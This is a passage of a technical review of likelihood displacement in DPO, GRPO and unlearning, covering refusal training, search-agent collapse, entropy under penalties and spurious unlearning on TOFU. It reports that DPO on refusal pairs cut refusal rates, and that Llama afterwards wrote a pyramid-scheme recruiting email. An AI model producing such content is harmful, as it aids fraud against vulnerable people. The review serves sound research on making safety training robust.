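Here $S_w$ is the sum of the hidden vectors over all positions of the preferred response, and $S_l$ is the same sum for the rejected one. If $S_w$ is (3, 0), the score is 0 for a rejected response with the same sum, −9 for one with the sum (0, 3), and +9 for one with the sum (6, 0). A higher score predicts a larger drop in the preferred response's probability.

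To test the score, the researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback and in a second dataset, AlpacaFarm. They took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, from lowest score to highest, and trained a separate copy of the model on each set. On UltraFeedback, the order of the sets by score exactly matched their order by how much log-probability the preferred responses lost, and in the low-scoring sets those responses gained log-probability. Two other measures predicted almost nothing. One was edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, and the other compared only the final hidden vectors.

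The score partly reflects length. Over 99 percent of the inner products between hidden vectors in Llama-3-8B were positive, so a long rejected response adds many positive terms. In the pairs with the highest scores, the rejected response was often longer than the preferred one. Razin and colleagues did not include length among the measures they compared, so it is unclear how much of the score's success comes from length. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several works blame pairs of similar responses for displacement but measure similarity in different ways, and concludes only that such pairs might contribute more than others.

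### Training to refuse that produced fewer refusals

Razin and colleagues then tested how displacement affects safety training. They took 435 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and set aside 15 percent for testing. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each wrote two answers to every request, and another model labeled the answers as refusals or non-refusals. Refusals always ranked above non-refusals, and a reward model ranked answers of the same type. For more than 70 percent of the requests, both answers were refusals, so training on most pairs rewarded one refusal and penalized another.

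After one pass of DPO over these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma-2B-IT. It fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. The Llama model twice refused to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme before training, but wrote it afterwards.

Training only on pairs with two refusals also lowered the refusal rate, even though those runs never rewarded a harmful answer. In runs that included pairs with two non-refusals, rewarding a harmful answer could have caused the drop by itself.

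In one of the Gemma pairs, both refusals begin with "I cannot provide", so the reward and the penalty cancel exactly on these words. After training, the model answered the same request with a list of steps. This pair could have changed the opening only through weights that the opening shares with later positions. Other pairs may also have contributed, and squeezing may have played a part in those whose two refusals begin differently.

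The researchers tried three remedies. They kept only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, which left roughly 18 pairs per model. Alternatively, they kept all the pairs and added a supervised term to the loss, which directly raises the log-probability of the preferred response. Finally, they replaced the data with refusals and non-refusals that other models had written and people had labeled. The table shows how the average log-probability of the preferred responses changed:

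| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on pairs with low CHES scores | −45.7 | −27.7 |
| DPO on human-labeled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 |

Both filtering and the supervised term prevented the drop in refusals, and filtering raised the refusal rate more. The preferred responses still lost log-probability after filtering, but this displacement was benign. A fall in the log-probability of particular refusals therefore does not by itself mean that the model refuses less often.

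Training on the human-labeled pairs also avoided the problem, even though other models had written the responses. Off-policy data can therefore work well if the two responses in a pair are clearly different. However, part of this success may come from the learning rate, which was a fifth of that in the other runs.

Filtering worked when the researchers kept up to 15 percent of the pairs, but refusal rates dropped when they kept more. In ordinary preference training, discarding so much data may hurt performance. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) selected 50 or 90 percent of UltraFeedback by CHES score to train Llama-3-8B. Both versions performed worse than the paper's own method, MixDPO, which keeps the difficult pairs.

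### Gradient entanglement

The preferred response's loss can also be expressed directly in terms of gradients. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, analyze the effect of one DPO step on a single pair. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. To first order,

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx C\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big)$$

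$$\Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx C\,\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

where $C$ is positive. Yuan and colleagues call this coupling gradient entanglement, because each response's change depends on the other's gradient through the inner product. The gap between the log-probabilities always grows or stays the same, since its change is $C\|g_w - g_l\|^2$. The individual changes can have other signs:

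| $\lVert g_w \rVert^2$ | $\lVert g_l \rVert^2$ | $g_w \cdot g_l$ | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 2 | $+2C$ | $-7C$ |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | $-1C$ | $-4C$ |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | $+4C$ | $+1C$ |

Only the first row has the intended result. In the last row, the rejected response becomes more likely because the reward for a similar response outweighs the penalty. Yuan and colleagues observed that the rejected response often had the larger gradient, which leads to the result in the second row. In their experiments on summarizing posts, both log-probabilities rose over some runs and fell over others.

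These formulas hold for any network, while Razin and colleagues' analysis assumes training can adjust each hidden vector freely. But the formulas determine only what happens to the two responses in the pair. Which other responses gain probability depends on how their gradients compare with $g_w - g_l$, just as the two-dimensional example compares the vector of "Yes" with the difference between "No" and "Never".

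Yuan and colleagues also show in simplified settings that the inner product can be large for complete responses even when it is small or negative for individual tokens. They therefore propose training on only some of the tokens. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that a few outlier tokens cause a significant part of displacement, which is another reason to use remedies that act on individual tokens.

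### When both responses shift together

In an extreme case, the probability goes to a token that appears unrelated to the task. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained models to rank responses by their average log-probability per token, without a reference model. Llama-2-7B learned to rank the best of four unseen responses first 99.5 percent of the time. But at the positions of the rejected responses, 89 percent of the probability lost by other tokens went to a single token, "textt". After 504 steps, almost every text the model wrote ended up repeating "textt".

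Li and colleagues traced this to the hidden vectors shifting in nearly the same direction at every position, in both preferred and rejected responses. In four runs that collapsed, they added this shift alone to the original model's hidden vectors. The log-probability of both responses fell by 15 to 65 per token, but the gap between them changed by only 0.2 to 2.7. The loss did little to restrain the shift because it depends on the gap. The token that took over was the one whose vector had the largest inner product with the shift.

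Further tests suggest that the shift plays a causal role. Adding it to an untrained model reproduced the repetition, but adding random shifts of the same length did not. Changing the loss to cancel the shift's effect on the scores of rejected responses prevented the collapse in Llama-2-7B.

Unlike in squeezing, the tokens that took over here typically started with log-probabilities 17 to 39 below those of the model's preferred tokens, making them at least 24 million times less likely. The collapse occurred in 14 of 17 base models with the per-token ranking loss. Ordinary DPO, which stops pushing at a much smaller gap per token, caused the same kind of shift but did not raise any single token's probability enough to cause a collapse.

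### Wrong answers that share steps with right ones

In GRPO, the model itself generates the penalized responses, and they often resemble the rewarded ones. If each complete response had its own logit, a first GRPO step with rewards of 1 and 0 would make every correct response in the group more likely. Deng and colleagues tested whether this happens in real models.

The researchers sampled eight answers to each mathematics question and kept the questions that got both right and wrong answers. For each question, they reset the model to its original weights, applied a single GRPO update, and measured the average change in the log-probability of the correct answers. They then repeated the test with all negative advantages set to zero. The models were Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

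Many correct answers became only slightly more likely, and some became less likely, especially in the DeepSeek model. Deng and colleagues call this lazy likelihood displacement. Without penalties, the likelihood of the correct answers that had gained the least often rose several times as much. Deng and colleagues reset the model for every question, so updates on other questions cannot explain the difference.

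Gains were smallest when the wrong answers were nearly right. One question was how many primes below 30 are odd. In one wrong answer, the model listed the primes correctly and explained which ones to count, but left out 29 in the final step and got 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalized every token in that answer, including the sound reasoning it shared with the correct answers. In another case, the model found the right answer but wrote it in the wrong format.

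Removing all the penalties is not a good remedy, because for some questions correct answers gained more probability with penalties than without them. In a full training run, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 39.8 percent on five mathematics benchmarks when only correct answers were rewarded, compared with 41.1 percent under GRPO, which also penalizes incorrect answers. The 1.3-point difference is weak evidence, since about half of it comes from one of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 competition.

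Deng and colleagues therefore weaken the penalty only on selected tokens. Each token in a wrong answer receives a score

$$s = \sum_{k} \alpha_k\, (h_k \cdot h)$$

where $h$ is the hidden vector used to predict that token, and the sum runs over all token positions $k$ in the correct answers. The coefficient $\alpha_k$ measures how similar the model's prediction errors are at the two positions. A high score means that penalizing the token would strongly reduce the probability of the correct answers. In the example about primes, high scores fell on words such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection".

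The method compares each score with a threshold based on how strongly the correct answers support one another, and weakens the penalty on tokens above it. In the test with single updates, removing these penalties entirely raised the gains of correct answers in all three models. Removing the same number of penalties at random helped much less, so the choice of tokens mattered. The average benchmark scores after full training were also higher:

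| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with selected penalties weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 9.5% | 11.7% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.1% | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1% | 41.1% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.4% | 33.9% | 36.3% |

The scores change in a consistent direction, but the benchmarks are small. For the 3B model, the improvement comes from one benchmark, AMC, where the score rose from 35.0 to 47.5 percent, while the average over the other four fell slightly. The single-update results are stronger evidence for the mechanism than these scores. *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) extends the analysis to tokens in correct answers and measures how each one affects the probability of the group's correct answers.

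### Collapse in search agents

Outputs share more steps when a model learns to use a search engine. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied models that write a search query, read the retrieved passages and then either search again or answer. GRPO rewards only the final answer, so a good query followed by a wrong answer is penalized.

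Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct went through three phases during training. At first, the log-probability of correct responses stayed almost constant while the average reward rose. From about step 60 to step 120, the log-probability declined slowly while the reward kept rising. After about step 120, the log-probability dropped sharply, the gradients grew rapidly, and training collapsed. In this last phase, a single update made the correct responses less likely for more than half of the tested questions.

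By step 140, about 60 percent of the wrong responses began with a correct search, meaning that the query retrieved the same documents as a query from a correct response. The log-probability of this first query fell faster than that of the text after it. The retrieved passages also lowered the probability of the text that followed them, because they differ from what the model would write.

Deng and colleagues call the process a "death spiral". As responses become less likely, penalizing them produces larger gradients, which further lower the probability of similar correct responses. Entropy rose sharply before the collapse, and the first query eventually turned into random tokens. Unlike in squeezing, the removed probability had spread over many tokens.

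Their remedy adds a loss term that counteracts falls in log-probability. The term applies to responses with an advantage of zero or more, and only when a whole query or answer has become less likely. Even then, it acts only on the tokens that lost probability. Without it, training collapsed within 300 steps in all four models tested, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and 7B. With a weight of 0.2, none collapsed. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a weight of 0.01 delayed the collapse only from about step 200 to step 220.

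Over seven question-answering benchmarks, the average share of exactly matching answers for the 7B base model rose from 35.0 percent with GRPO to 48.0 percent, a relative gain of 37.1 percent. For the 3B base model, it rose from 31.2 to 36.0 percent, and to 44.0 percent with a variant that protects the final answer less to encourage further searches. Deng and colleagues report this last gain as 45.2 percent, but an increase from 31.2 to 44.0 is a gain of 41 percent. The GRPO scores come from an earlier project's best models before collapse, so collapse does not inflate the gains.

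The added term counteracts any fall in the probability of correct responses, whatever caused the fall. Its success is therefore good evidence that the fall contributes to the collapse, but not that shared searches are the main cause of the fall.

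## Penalizing the model's own samples: more variety or less?

When a model trains on its own samples, most penalties fall on outputs it was likely to produce, so the damage from penalizing improbable text should be smaller. But researchers disagree about how these penalties affect the variety of a model's answers. Zhu and colleagues argue that penalizing wrong answers spreads probability over plausible alternatives and keeps the answers varied, while Peng and colleagues argue that the most likely alternative takes most of the removed probability, which makes the answers more alike. Both groups use the same formula, in which a penalty raises the logits of the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities.

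Both also measure variety with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a problem in 2 percent of its attempts has a 99 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, while a model that always repeats the same wrong answer never solves it.

### Training on wrong answers alone

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, with eight samples per problem. In one version of the training, only wrong answers produced updates, and in another, only right answers did. PPO and GRPO, which use both kinds, served as comparisons. The table gives pass@k in percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of test problems:

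| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 | AMC23, k = 1 | AMC23, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |

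Penalizing only wrong answers raised pass@1 on MATH by 12.5 points, almost as much as GRPO did. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model matched the base model on MATH and AMC23 and solved two more of the 30 AIME problems.

Training only on right answers also improved single attempts, but the model gained less from additional ones. Zhu and colleagues write that it fell below the base model beyond k = 8 attempts, but their scores vary by benchmark. The model was already behind at k = 4 on MATH and at k = 8 on AMC23, but it stayed close to the base model on AIME 2025 up to k = 128.

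Entropy on test problems followed the same pattern. It stayed near the base model's level when training used only wrong answers, dropped quickly when it used only right ones, and fell gradually under PPO and GRPO.

Qwen3-4B has a "thinking" mode, where it reasons at length before answering. The researchers trained and tested it with this mode off to see whether training could bring out an ability the model was known to have. With thinking on, the original model scored 94.5 percent on MATH at k = 1 and 97.8 percent at k = 64. With thinking off, training on wrong answers brought its scores to 94.0 and 98.0 percent, and GRPO brought them to 93.9 and 98.2 percent. Training on right answers alone did not improve the model and lowered its scores on MATH and AMC23.

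In on-policy training, rewarding only right answers and penalizing only wrong ones differ by little more than a constant baseline, so their average updates should be nearly the same. The large gap between their results must come from details of a real run, such as the limited number of samples, clipping, and several updates per batch. The gap resembles what Chung and colleagues found in bandits, where a low baseline made the program commit to an action early and a high one kept it exploring. The comparison with PPO and GRPO is harder to interpret because those runs had a small KL penalty and the one-sided runs had none.

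### What the gains reveal about unsampled answers

The test problems did not occur in training, so the training runs never sampled the right answers that raised the scores or the wrong answers they replaced. The constraint that probabilities sum to one therefore cannot explain the improvement by itself. Penalties on the training problems must also have changed features that the model uses on the test problems.

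The results do not show that the model learned to solve problems it could not solve before. On MATH, pass@256 was 96.9 percent both before and after training on wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues conclude that such training refines existing knowledge rather than introducing entirely new behaviors.

The tests could also have missed probability that moved to implausible text. At each step, the program sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 95 percent of the probability, which hides any gains among the less likely tokens. Pass@k also doesn't distinguish implausible wrong answers from plausible ones.

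Zhu and colleagues argue that penalties are gentle because they stop once the model no longer makes mistakes on a problem, whereas rewards continue to sharpen answers it has already mastered. But performance declined when they trained on wrong answers for hundreds of steps. They avoided this by also rewarding right answers at a tenth of the weight. On MATH, this mixture scored 76.6 percent at k = 1 and 96.7 percent at k = 256.

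### Tracking tokens by rank

Peng and colleagues repeated this setup with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on easier problems. At every position in the sampled responses, they ranked the tokens by probability, then averaged the log-probabilities at each rank across positions.

Under GRPO, the average log-probability of the Qwen model's top-ranked token rose to almost 0, a probability near 1. The average fell below −8 for the second-ranked token, a probability of about 0.0003, and below −10 for the third. Training only on right answers strengthened this concentration, while training only on wrong answers slowed it but did not stop it.

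Concentration reduces the benefit of taking more samples. If token $v$ has probability $p_v$, the expected number of different tokens among $K$ independent samples is

$$\sum_v \big(1-(1-p_v)^K\big)$$

If three possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, eight samples contain 2.8 different tokens on average. If the probabilities are 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005, the average falls to 1.15, so nearly all of the eight responses continue the same way.

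These measurements are compatible with the nearly constant entropy that Zhu and colleagues found. If the second-ranked token's probability falls from 0.001 to 0.0001 and the top-ranked token's rises by the same amount, the second token's log-probability drops by 2.3, but the entropy at that position drops by less than 0.01. Average log-probabilities are sensitive to changes among tokens that the model almost never samples, while entropy mostly reflects positions with several plausible tokens.

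Peng and colleagues attribute the remaining concentration to squeezing. The tracking fits this explanation but does not rule out others. A model may also become more certain because it has learned to solve the problems.

### Likely mistakes and unlikely mistakes

The two accounts describe penalties on different tokens. By the threshold formula, a small penalty on the likeliest token raises all the others, while a penalty on a less likely one can benefit the likeliest at the expense of the rest. The table shows the first-order change in entropy after one ordinary gradient step with $a = 0.1$, for a moderately uneven distribution and a sharply peaked one:

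| Penalized token | Probabilities 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | Probabilities 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest | +0.014 | +0.0003 |
| Second | −0.033 | −0.013 |
| Third | −0.032 | −0.013 |

In the peaked distribution, one penalty on a rare token cancels 49 penalties on the dominant one. But the model also samples the dominant token 49 times as often as the two rare ones combined. If all three tokens lead to wrong answers equally often, the changes average to zero in both columns, as they must under a constant penalty.

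Training on wrong answers therefore increases variety at a position if the most likely token causes a disproportionate share of the errors, and reduces variety if the less likely tokens do. This could explain why such training preserves variety at first but still concentrates probability over time. As the model improves, its most likely tokens are right more often, and more of the remaining penalties fall on unlikely tokens.

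Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *BAPO*, derive a general rule of this kind for PPO and GRPO:

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}\big(\log \pi(y),\; A(y)\,X(y)\big)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, $\eta$ the learning rate and $A$ the advantage. $X$ is 1 if clipping lets the token contribute to the update and 0 otherwise. Entropy falls when likely tokens have higher advantages than unlikely ones. Penalizing a token raises entropy if the token was likely and lowers it if the token was unlikely. Rewards have the opposite effect.

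Xi and colleagues tested the rule by changing the clipping limits. Raising the upper limit, which lets more rewards for unlikely tokens affect the update, improved performance and counteracted the fall in entropy. Loosening the lower limit, which lets more penalties on unlikely tokens affect the update, worsened performance and made entropy collapse faster. These results agree with what Park and colleagues found when they tested each limit separately. Xi and colleagues' method, BAPO, adjusts both limits for every batch until rewarded tokens contribute a set share of the loss.

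Entropy can fall without squeezing. For independent logits, the covariance formula describes the natural policy gradient, under which the probabilities of all unpenalized tokens grow by the same factor. Penalizing a rare token still lowers entropy in this case, because that token becomes even rarer.

Huo and colleagues also distinguish between balanced and peaked distributions, and they blame squeezing for the limits of GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000 questions and tested it every 100 steps. Its pass@128 on AIME 2025 did not rise steadily in any run. But GRPO also rewards right answers, and those rewards concentrate probability by themselves, so this result cannot show how much the penalties contributed.

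According to *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?*, unlikely tokens dominate the gradient when training takes only a few steps on each batch. With more steps, their probability ratios spread so widely that clipping removes many of these tokens from the gradient, and likelier tokens dominate instead. In one comparison, the clipped update from several steps pointed about 47 degrees away from a single on-policy update of similar size.

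Xi and colleagues found that entropy fell faster as the samples became staler, which happens when training takes more steps per batch. With more steps, clipping removes more of the penalties on unlikely tokens, which might help preserve variety, but it also removes rewards that would have spread probability to unlikely tokens.

### A stronger penalty on the top choice

If penalizing the most likely token preserves variety and penalizing other tokens reduces it, a trainer should strengthen only the penalties on the most likely token. Peng and colleagues' method, Candidate-aware Support Preservation (CaSP), does this by multiplying a token's penalty by 1.1 when the token appears in a wrong answer and was also the model's top choice. When a token in a right answer earns a reward, CaSP divides 1 percent of the upward push equally among the three most likely tokens. In the mathematics experiments,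 they applied both changes only to the 20 percent of positions with the highest entropy, where several next tokens are plausible.

The table gives average scores in percent on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, k = 1 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, k = 256 | Llama-3.2-3B, k = 1 | Llama-3.2-3B, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 25.8 | 76.4 | 14.2 | 68.9 |
| GRPO | 41.7 | 76.1 | 23.3 | 69.5 |
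| Right answers only | 39.5 | 72.5 | 20.6 | 67.8 |
| Wrong answers only | 39.5 | 80.3 | 22.5 | 69.7 |
| GRPO with the stronger penalty alone | 42.8 | 79.9 | – | – |
| CaSP | 43.4 | 80.5 | 24.0 | 70.8 |

The stronger penalty accounts for most of CaSP's gain over GRPO at k = 256. That is a large effect for a 10 percent change at a minority of positions, and it supports the idea that it matters which tokens are penalized. The scores also reproduce Zhu and colleagues' main result, since training on wrong answers alone did almost as well as CaSP at k = 256, though worse in single attempts. For the Llama model, the differences at k = 256 are small.

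Some individual scores are noisy. Peng and colleagues report CaSP's pass@256 on AIME 2024 as 78.0 percent in one comparison and 84.0 in another with the same model and sampling temperature, although the six-benchmark average was 80.5 both times. On the larger Qwen2.5-32B, GRPO lowered pass@128 from 75.9 to 71.6 percent, while the better of two CaSP settings reached 76.5.

Spreading probability without regard to plausibility works less well. In a toy problem with three successive choices and four options for each, six of the 64 possible sequences earned a reward. GRPO converged on one of them. GRPO with an entropy bonus found all six, but only 48 percent of its outputs were correct. CaSP found all six, and every output was correct.

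However, CaSP depends on the model's existing ranking, so its smoothing cannot directly help a good token that is not among the top few. When Peng and colleagues applied CaSP at every position instead of only the uncertain ones, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pass@1 fell from 43.4 to 34.1 percent.

Heavy penalties failed on logic puzzles, where the model had little knowledge to refine. Qwen2.5-7B initially solved 3.1 percent of the puzzles in one attempt and 28.7 percent in 128 attempts. GRPO raised these scores to 34.0 and 48.6 percent. The mixture that gives right answers a tenth of the weight lowered the initial scores to 0.8 and 3.9 percent.

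In a group of 16 samples with one right answer, this mixture gives the penalties a total weight 150 times that of the reward. CaSP reached 34.6 and 55.1 percent, but it had the advantage of starting with 50 steps of ordinary GRPO.

### Changing the balance during training

Entropy can stay high while useful variety declines. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion- and a 32-billion-parameter model on 25,000 programming problems, varying the weight of failures relative to successes. Extra weight on successes made entropy collapse. Extra weight on failures kept entropy high and made the models learn quickly at first, but the reward later declined and pass@100, the share of problems solved at least once in 100 attempts, fell. Across the methods they compared, entropy was not correlated with pass@100.

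As printed, their formula for the change in entropy implies that extra weight on successes raises entropy, but they write that it lowers entropy, and their measurements also show a decrease.

To find out why pass@100 fell, the researchers examined how training had changed the 7B model's parameters. When failures had extra weight, up to 90 percent of the total change was in the output layer, compared with less than 10 percent when successes and failures had equal weight. Within that layer, a single direction accounted for 78 to 96 percent of the change, compared with about 61 percent under equal weighting. A change along one direction shifts the logits in the same pattern in every context, varying only in strength, so the model cannot learn different corrections for different problems from it.

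Decugis and colleagues attribute this to the diversity of wrong answers, whose hidden vectors resemble one another less than those of right answers. When training adds up many penalties, the differences cancel, leaving mainly a shared component that suppresses tokens that do not belong in code. This may also be why training on wrong answers alone deteriorates in long runs, though Zhu and colleagues did not examine the weights.

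Their method, FADE, starts with equal weights for successes and failures. Once entropy falls below half its initial value, it strengthens the penalties, up to about 3.3 times their normal weight. It also emphasizes hard problems early in training and relaxes this emphasis as the model improves. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, FADE had a higher pass@k than GRPO and the best fixed weights at every k. The 7B model's pass@1 peaked 20,000 steps earlier than with the best fixed weights, and the 32B model's peaked 2,000 steps earlier. Removing the change in penalties caused entropy to collapse, and removing the emphasis on hard problems made the model lose variety.

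The evidence is weaker for questions without a single right answer. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAPO*, trained Qwen3-8B to answer medical questions from two Chinese datasets. Their reward combined correct formatting, overlap with a reference answer, relevance to it, and another model's rating of the reasoning. They counted an answer as negative if its reward was below the average for its group of four. Training only on negative answers raised entropy and lengthened responses, while training only on the others lowered entropy and shortened responses.

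On the urology dataset, giving negative answers five times the weight of positive ones produced the best results. The advantage was not clear on the other dataset, where two runs with this ratio but different overall weights had relevance scores of 0.754 and 0.793, and training on negative answers alone reached 0.792.

More variety also did not mean better answers. On that second dataset, a model acting as judge gave average scores of 0.544 after training on negative answers alone, 0.649 after GRPO and 0.783 after training on positive answers alone.

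EAPO lowers the weight of positive answers when entropy falls below its initial level and raises it when entropy rises above that level. This kept entropy stable, while training with negative answers alone or with a fixed ratio of one to five made entropy grow out of control. But EAPO's average score on the urology questions was only slightly higher than that of negative answers alone (0.664 versus 0.662), and this average excluded the judge's ratings.

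### When every sample is wrong

If a group of samples contains a right answer, a reward can raise that answer's probability directly, but if every answer is wrong, nothing in the group indicates where the removed probability should go. Such groups are common on hard problems. In *Don't Waste Mistakes*, Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics problems, using 16 samples per question. All 16 samples were wrong in nearly 45 percent of the groups early in training and still in about 35 percent at the end.

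GRPO makes no update from these groups. A fixed penalty for every wrong answer, as in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, does produce updates, but they may raise the right answer's probability very little. Suppose one wrong answer has a probability of 0.6, another has 0.399, and the right answer has 0.001. If training eliminates the first wrong answer and its probability is redistributed proportionally, the second rises to 0.9975 and the right answer to only 0.0025. Eliminating the second would leave only the right answer, but real problems have far more wrong answers than training could eliminate one by one.

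In the logic-puzzle runs that failed, Peng and colleagues used dynamic sampling, which discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. All-wrong groups therefore cannot explain the failure, and penalties can make training fail even when every group contains a right answer.

Feng and colleagues make all-wrong groups usable by penalizing confident mistakes more heavily. Their method gives a wrong answer with probability $\pi$ the reward

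$$\tilde r = -\frac{\pi}{D-\pi}$$

where $D$ is 1 if the question has only one correct answer and smaller if it has several. The method then computes advantages from these rewards in the same way as GRPO. Take four wrong answers to a question with $D = 1$:

| Probability of the wrong answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1.00 | −1.70 |
| 0.20 | −0.25 | +0.27 |
| 0.10 | −0.11 | +0.64 |
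| 0.05 | −0.05 | +0.79 |

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the three less confident mistakes, which earn more reward than the other mistakes in the group, receive positive advantages. Training therefore pushes their probabilities up even though they are wrong, and this increase is in addition to any probability they gain through the sum-to-one constraint.

Promoting these answers makes the model try alternatives to its most common mistake, which can help it find the right answer. Once it samples a right answer, GRPO can reward that answer directly. In experiments with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-3B, the method outperformed GRPO on MATH at every k tested, with the largest gains on the hardest problems.

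## Suppressing one wording versus suppressing a behavior

A negative update lowers the probability of one output, a particular string of tokens. Developers usually want to suppress a behavior, such as revealing someone's address, and many different strings can reveal the same address. The probability of the behavior is the total probability of all these strings, so it can stay high after training has practically eliminated one of them.

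Suppose a model reveals an address with the sentence "She lives at 12 Elm Street" 60 percent of the time, reveals it in other words 30 percent of the time, and refuses the other 10 percent. If training eliminates the first sentence and its probability is redistributed proportionally, the other wordings rise to 75 percent and refusals to 25 percent. The model still reveals the address 75 percent of the time, down from 90 percent.

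With the ordinary softmax gradient, penalizing one wording can make the behavior more likely. Suppose a model reveals an address in one sentence with probability 0.80, reveals it in another with probability 0.05, and refuses with probability 0.15, and each of these outputs has its own logit. A small penalty on the rarer sentence, with $a = 0.1$, lowers the probabilities of that sentence and the refusal by about 0.7 percentage points each. The common sentence gains about 1.4 points, so the chance of revealing the address rises from 85.0 to 85.7 percent.

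In a real network, different wordings of an answer share features, so penalizing one can also make the others less likely. Unlearning is a direct test of whether this effect is stronger than the shift of probability toward the other wordings, because the training data often contain only one answer to each question the model should no longer answer.

### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization

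In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue that "machine unlearning" should mean making a model approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without the unwanted data. Making a string unlikely is not enough. A model that refuses every question will not reproduce the string, but it behaves differently from the retrained model, which might give a reasonable guess.

The TOFU benchmark allows this comparison. It contains 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200 authors and then try to make it forget some of them, for example 10 percent. A second model, fine-tuned only on the remaining authors, serves as the reference.

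The simplest method is gradient ascent, which applies an ordinary negative update to every token of the recorded answer $y$ to a question $x$. It repeats this for all the unwanted answers and does not weaken the update once an answer has become improbable.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that gradient ascent improves forgetting only briefly before the model starts to write gibberish. Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), is the DPO loss without the preferred response. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning, and the loss for one answer is

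$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^\beta}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^\beta + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^\beta}$$

The weight $W$ starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is still 0.77 when the answer is a hundred times less likely than before, but only 0.013 when its log-probability has fallen by 50. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent.

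Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simple logistic model, the weights drift from their starting point linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. When they trained Llama-2-7B-chat to forget 10 percent of the TOFU authors, only NPO combined with continued training on the other authors passed the test for similarity to the retrained model while largely preserving Llama's other abilities.

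### Spurious unlearning

*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines what models write after such training. One TOFU question asks in which language the fictional author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes her books. Before unlearning, Llama 3.2 1B reproduced the dataset's answer, that she writes in English to reach a global audience. After NPO, it answered, "She mainly writes in English."

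The model still gave the information in other words, even though its scores on the usual measures had improved. The score for the recorded answer's probability had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06, and ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with that answer, had fallen from 1.00 to 0.20. Li and colleagues call this combination spurious unlearning. Gradient ascent produced a different failure, in which the model repeated the word "always", even when asked about authors it was supposed to remember, and the scores fell to zero.

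To find where the probability had gone, Li and colleagues generated alternative answers from the original model with beam search, which extends several partial responses in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. They sorted them by probability into a high band (the top 20 percent), a middle band (the next 40 percent) and a low band (the remaining 40 percent). A language model then rated how close each answer was in meaning to the recorded one.

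Answers in the high band were the most similar in meaning, closely followed by the model's answers after NPO. The answers after NPO were more similar than those in the middle band and much more similar than the retrained model's. The comparison with the retrained model matters because a model that has never encountered Hsiao Yun-Hwa might also guess "English".

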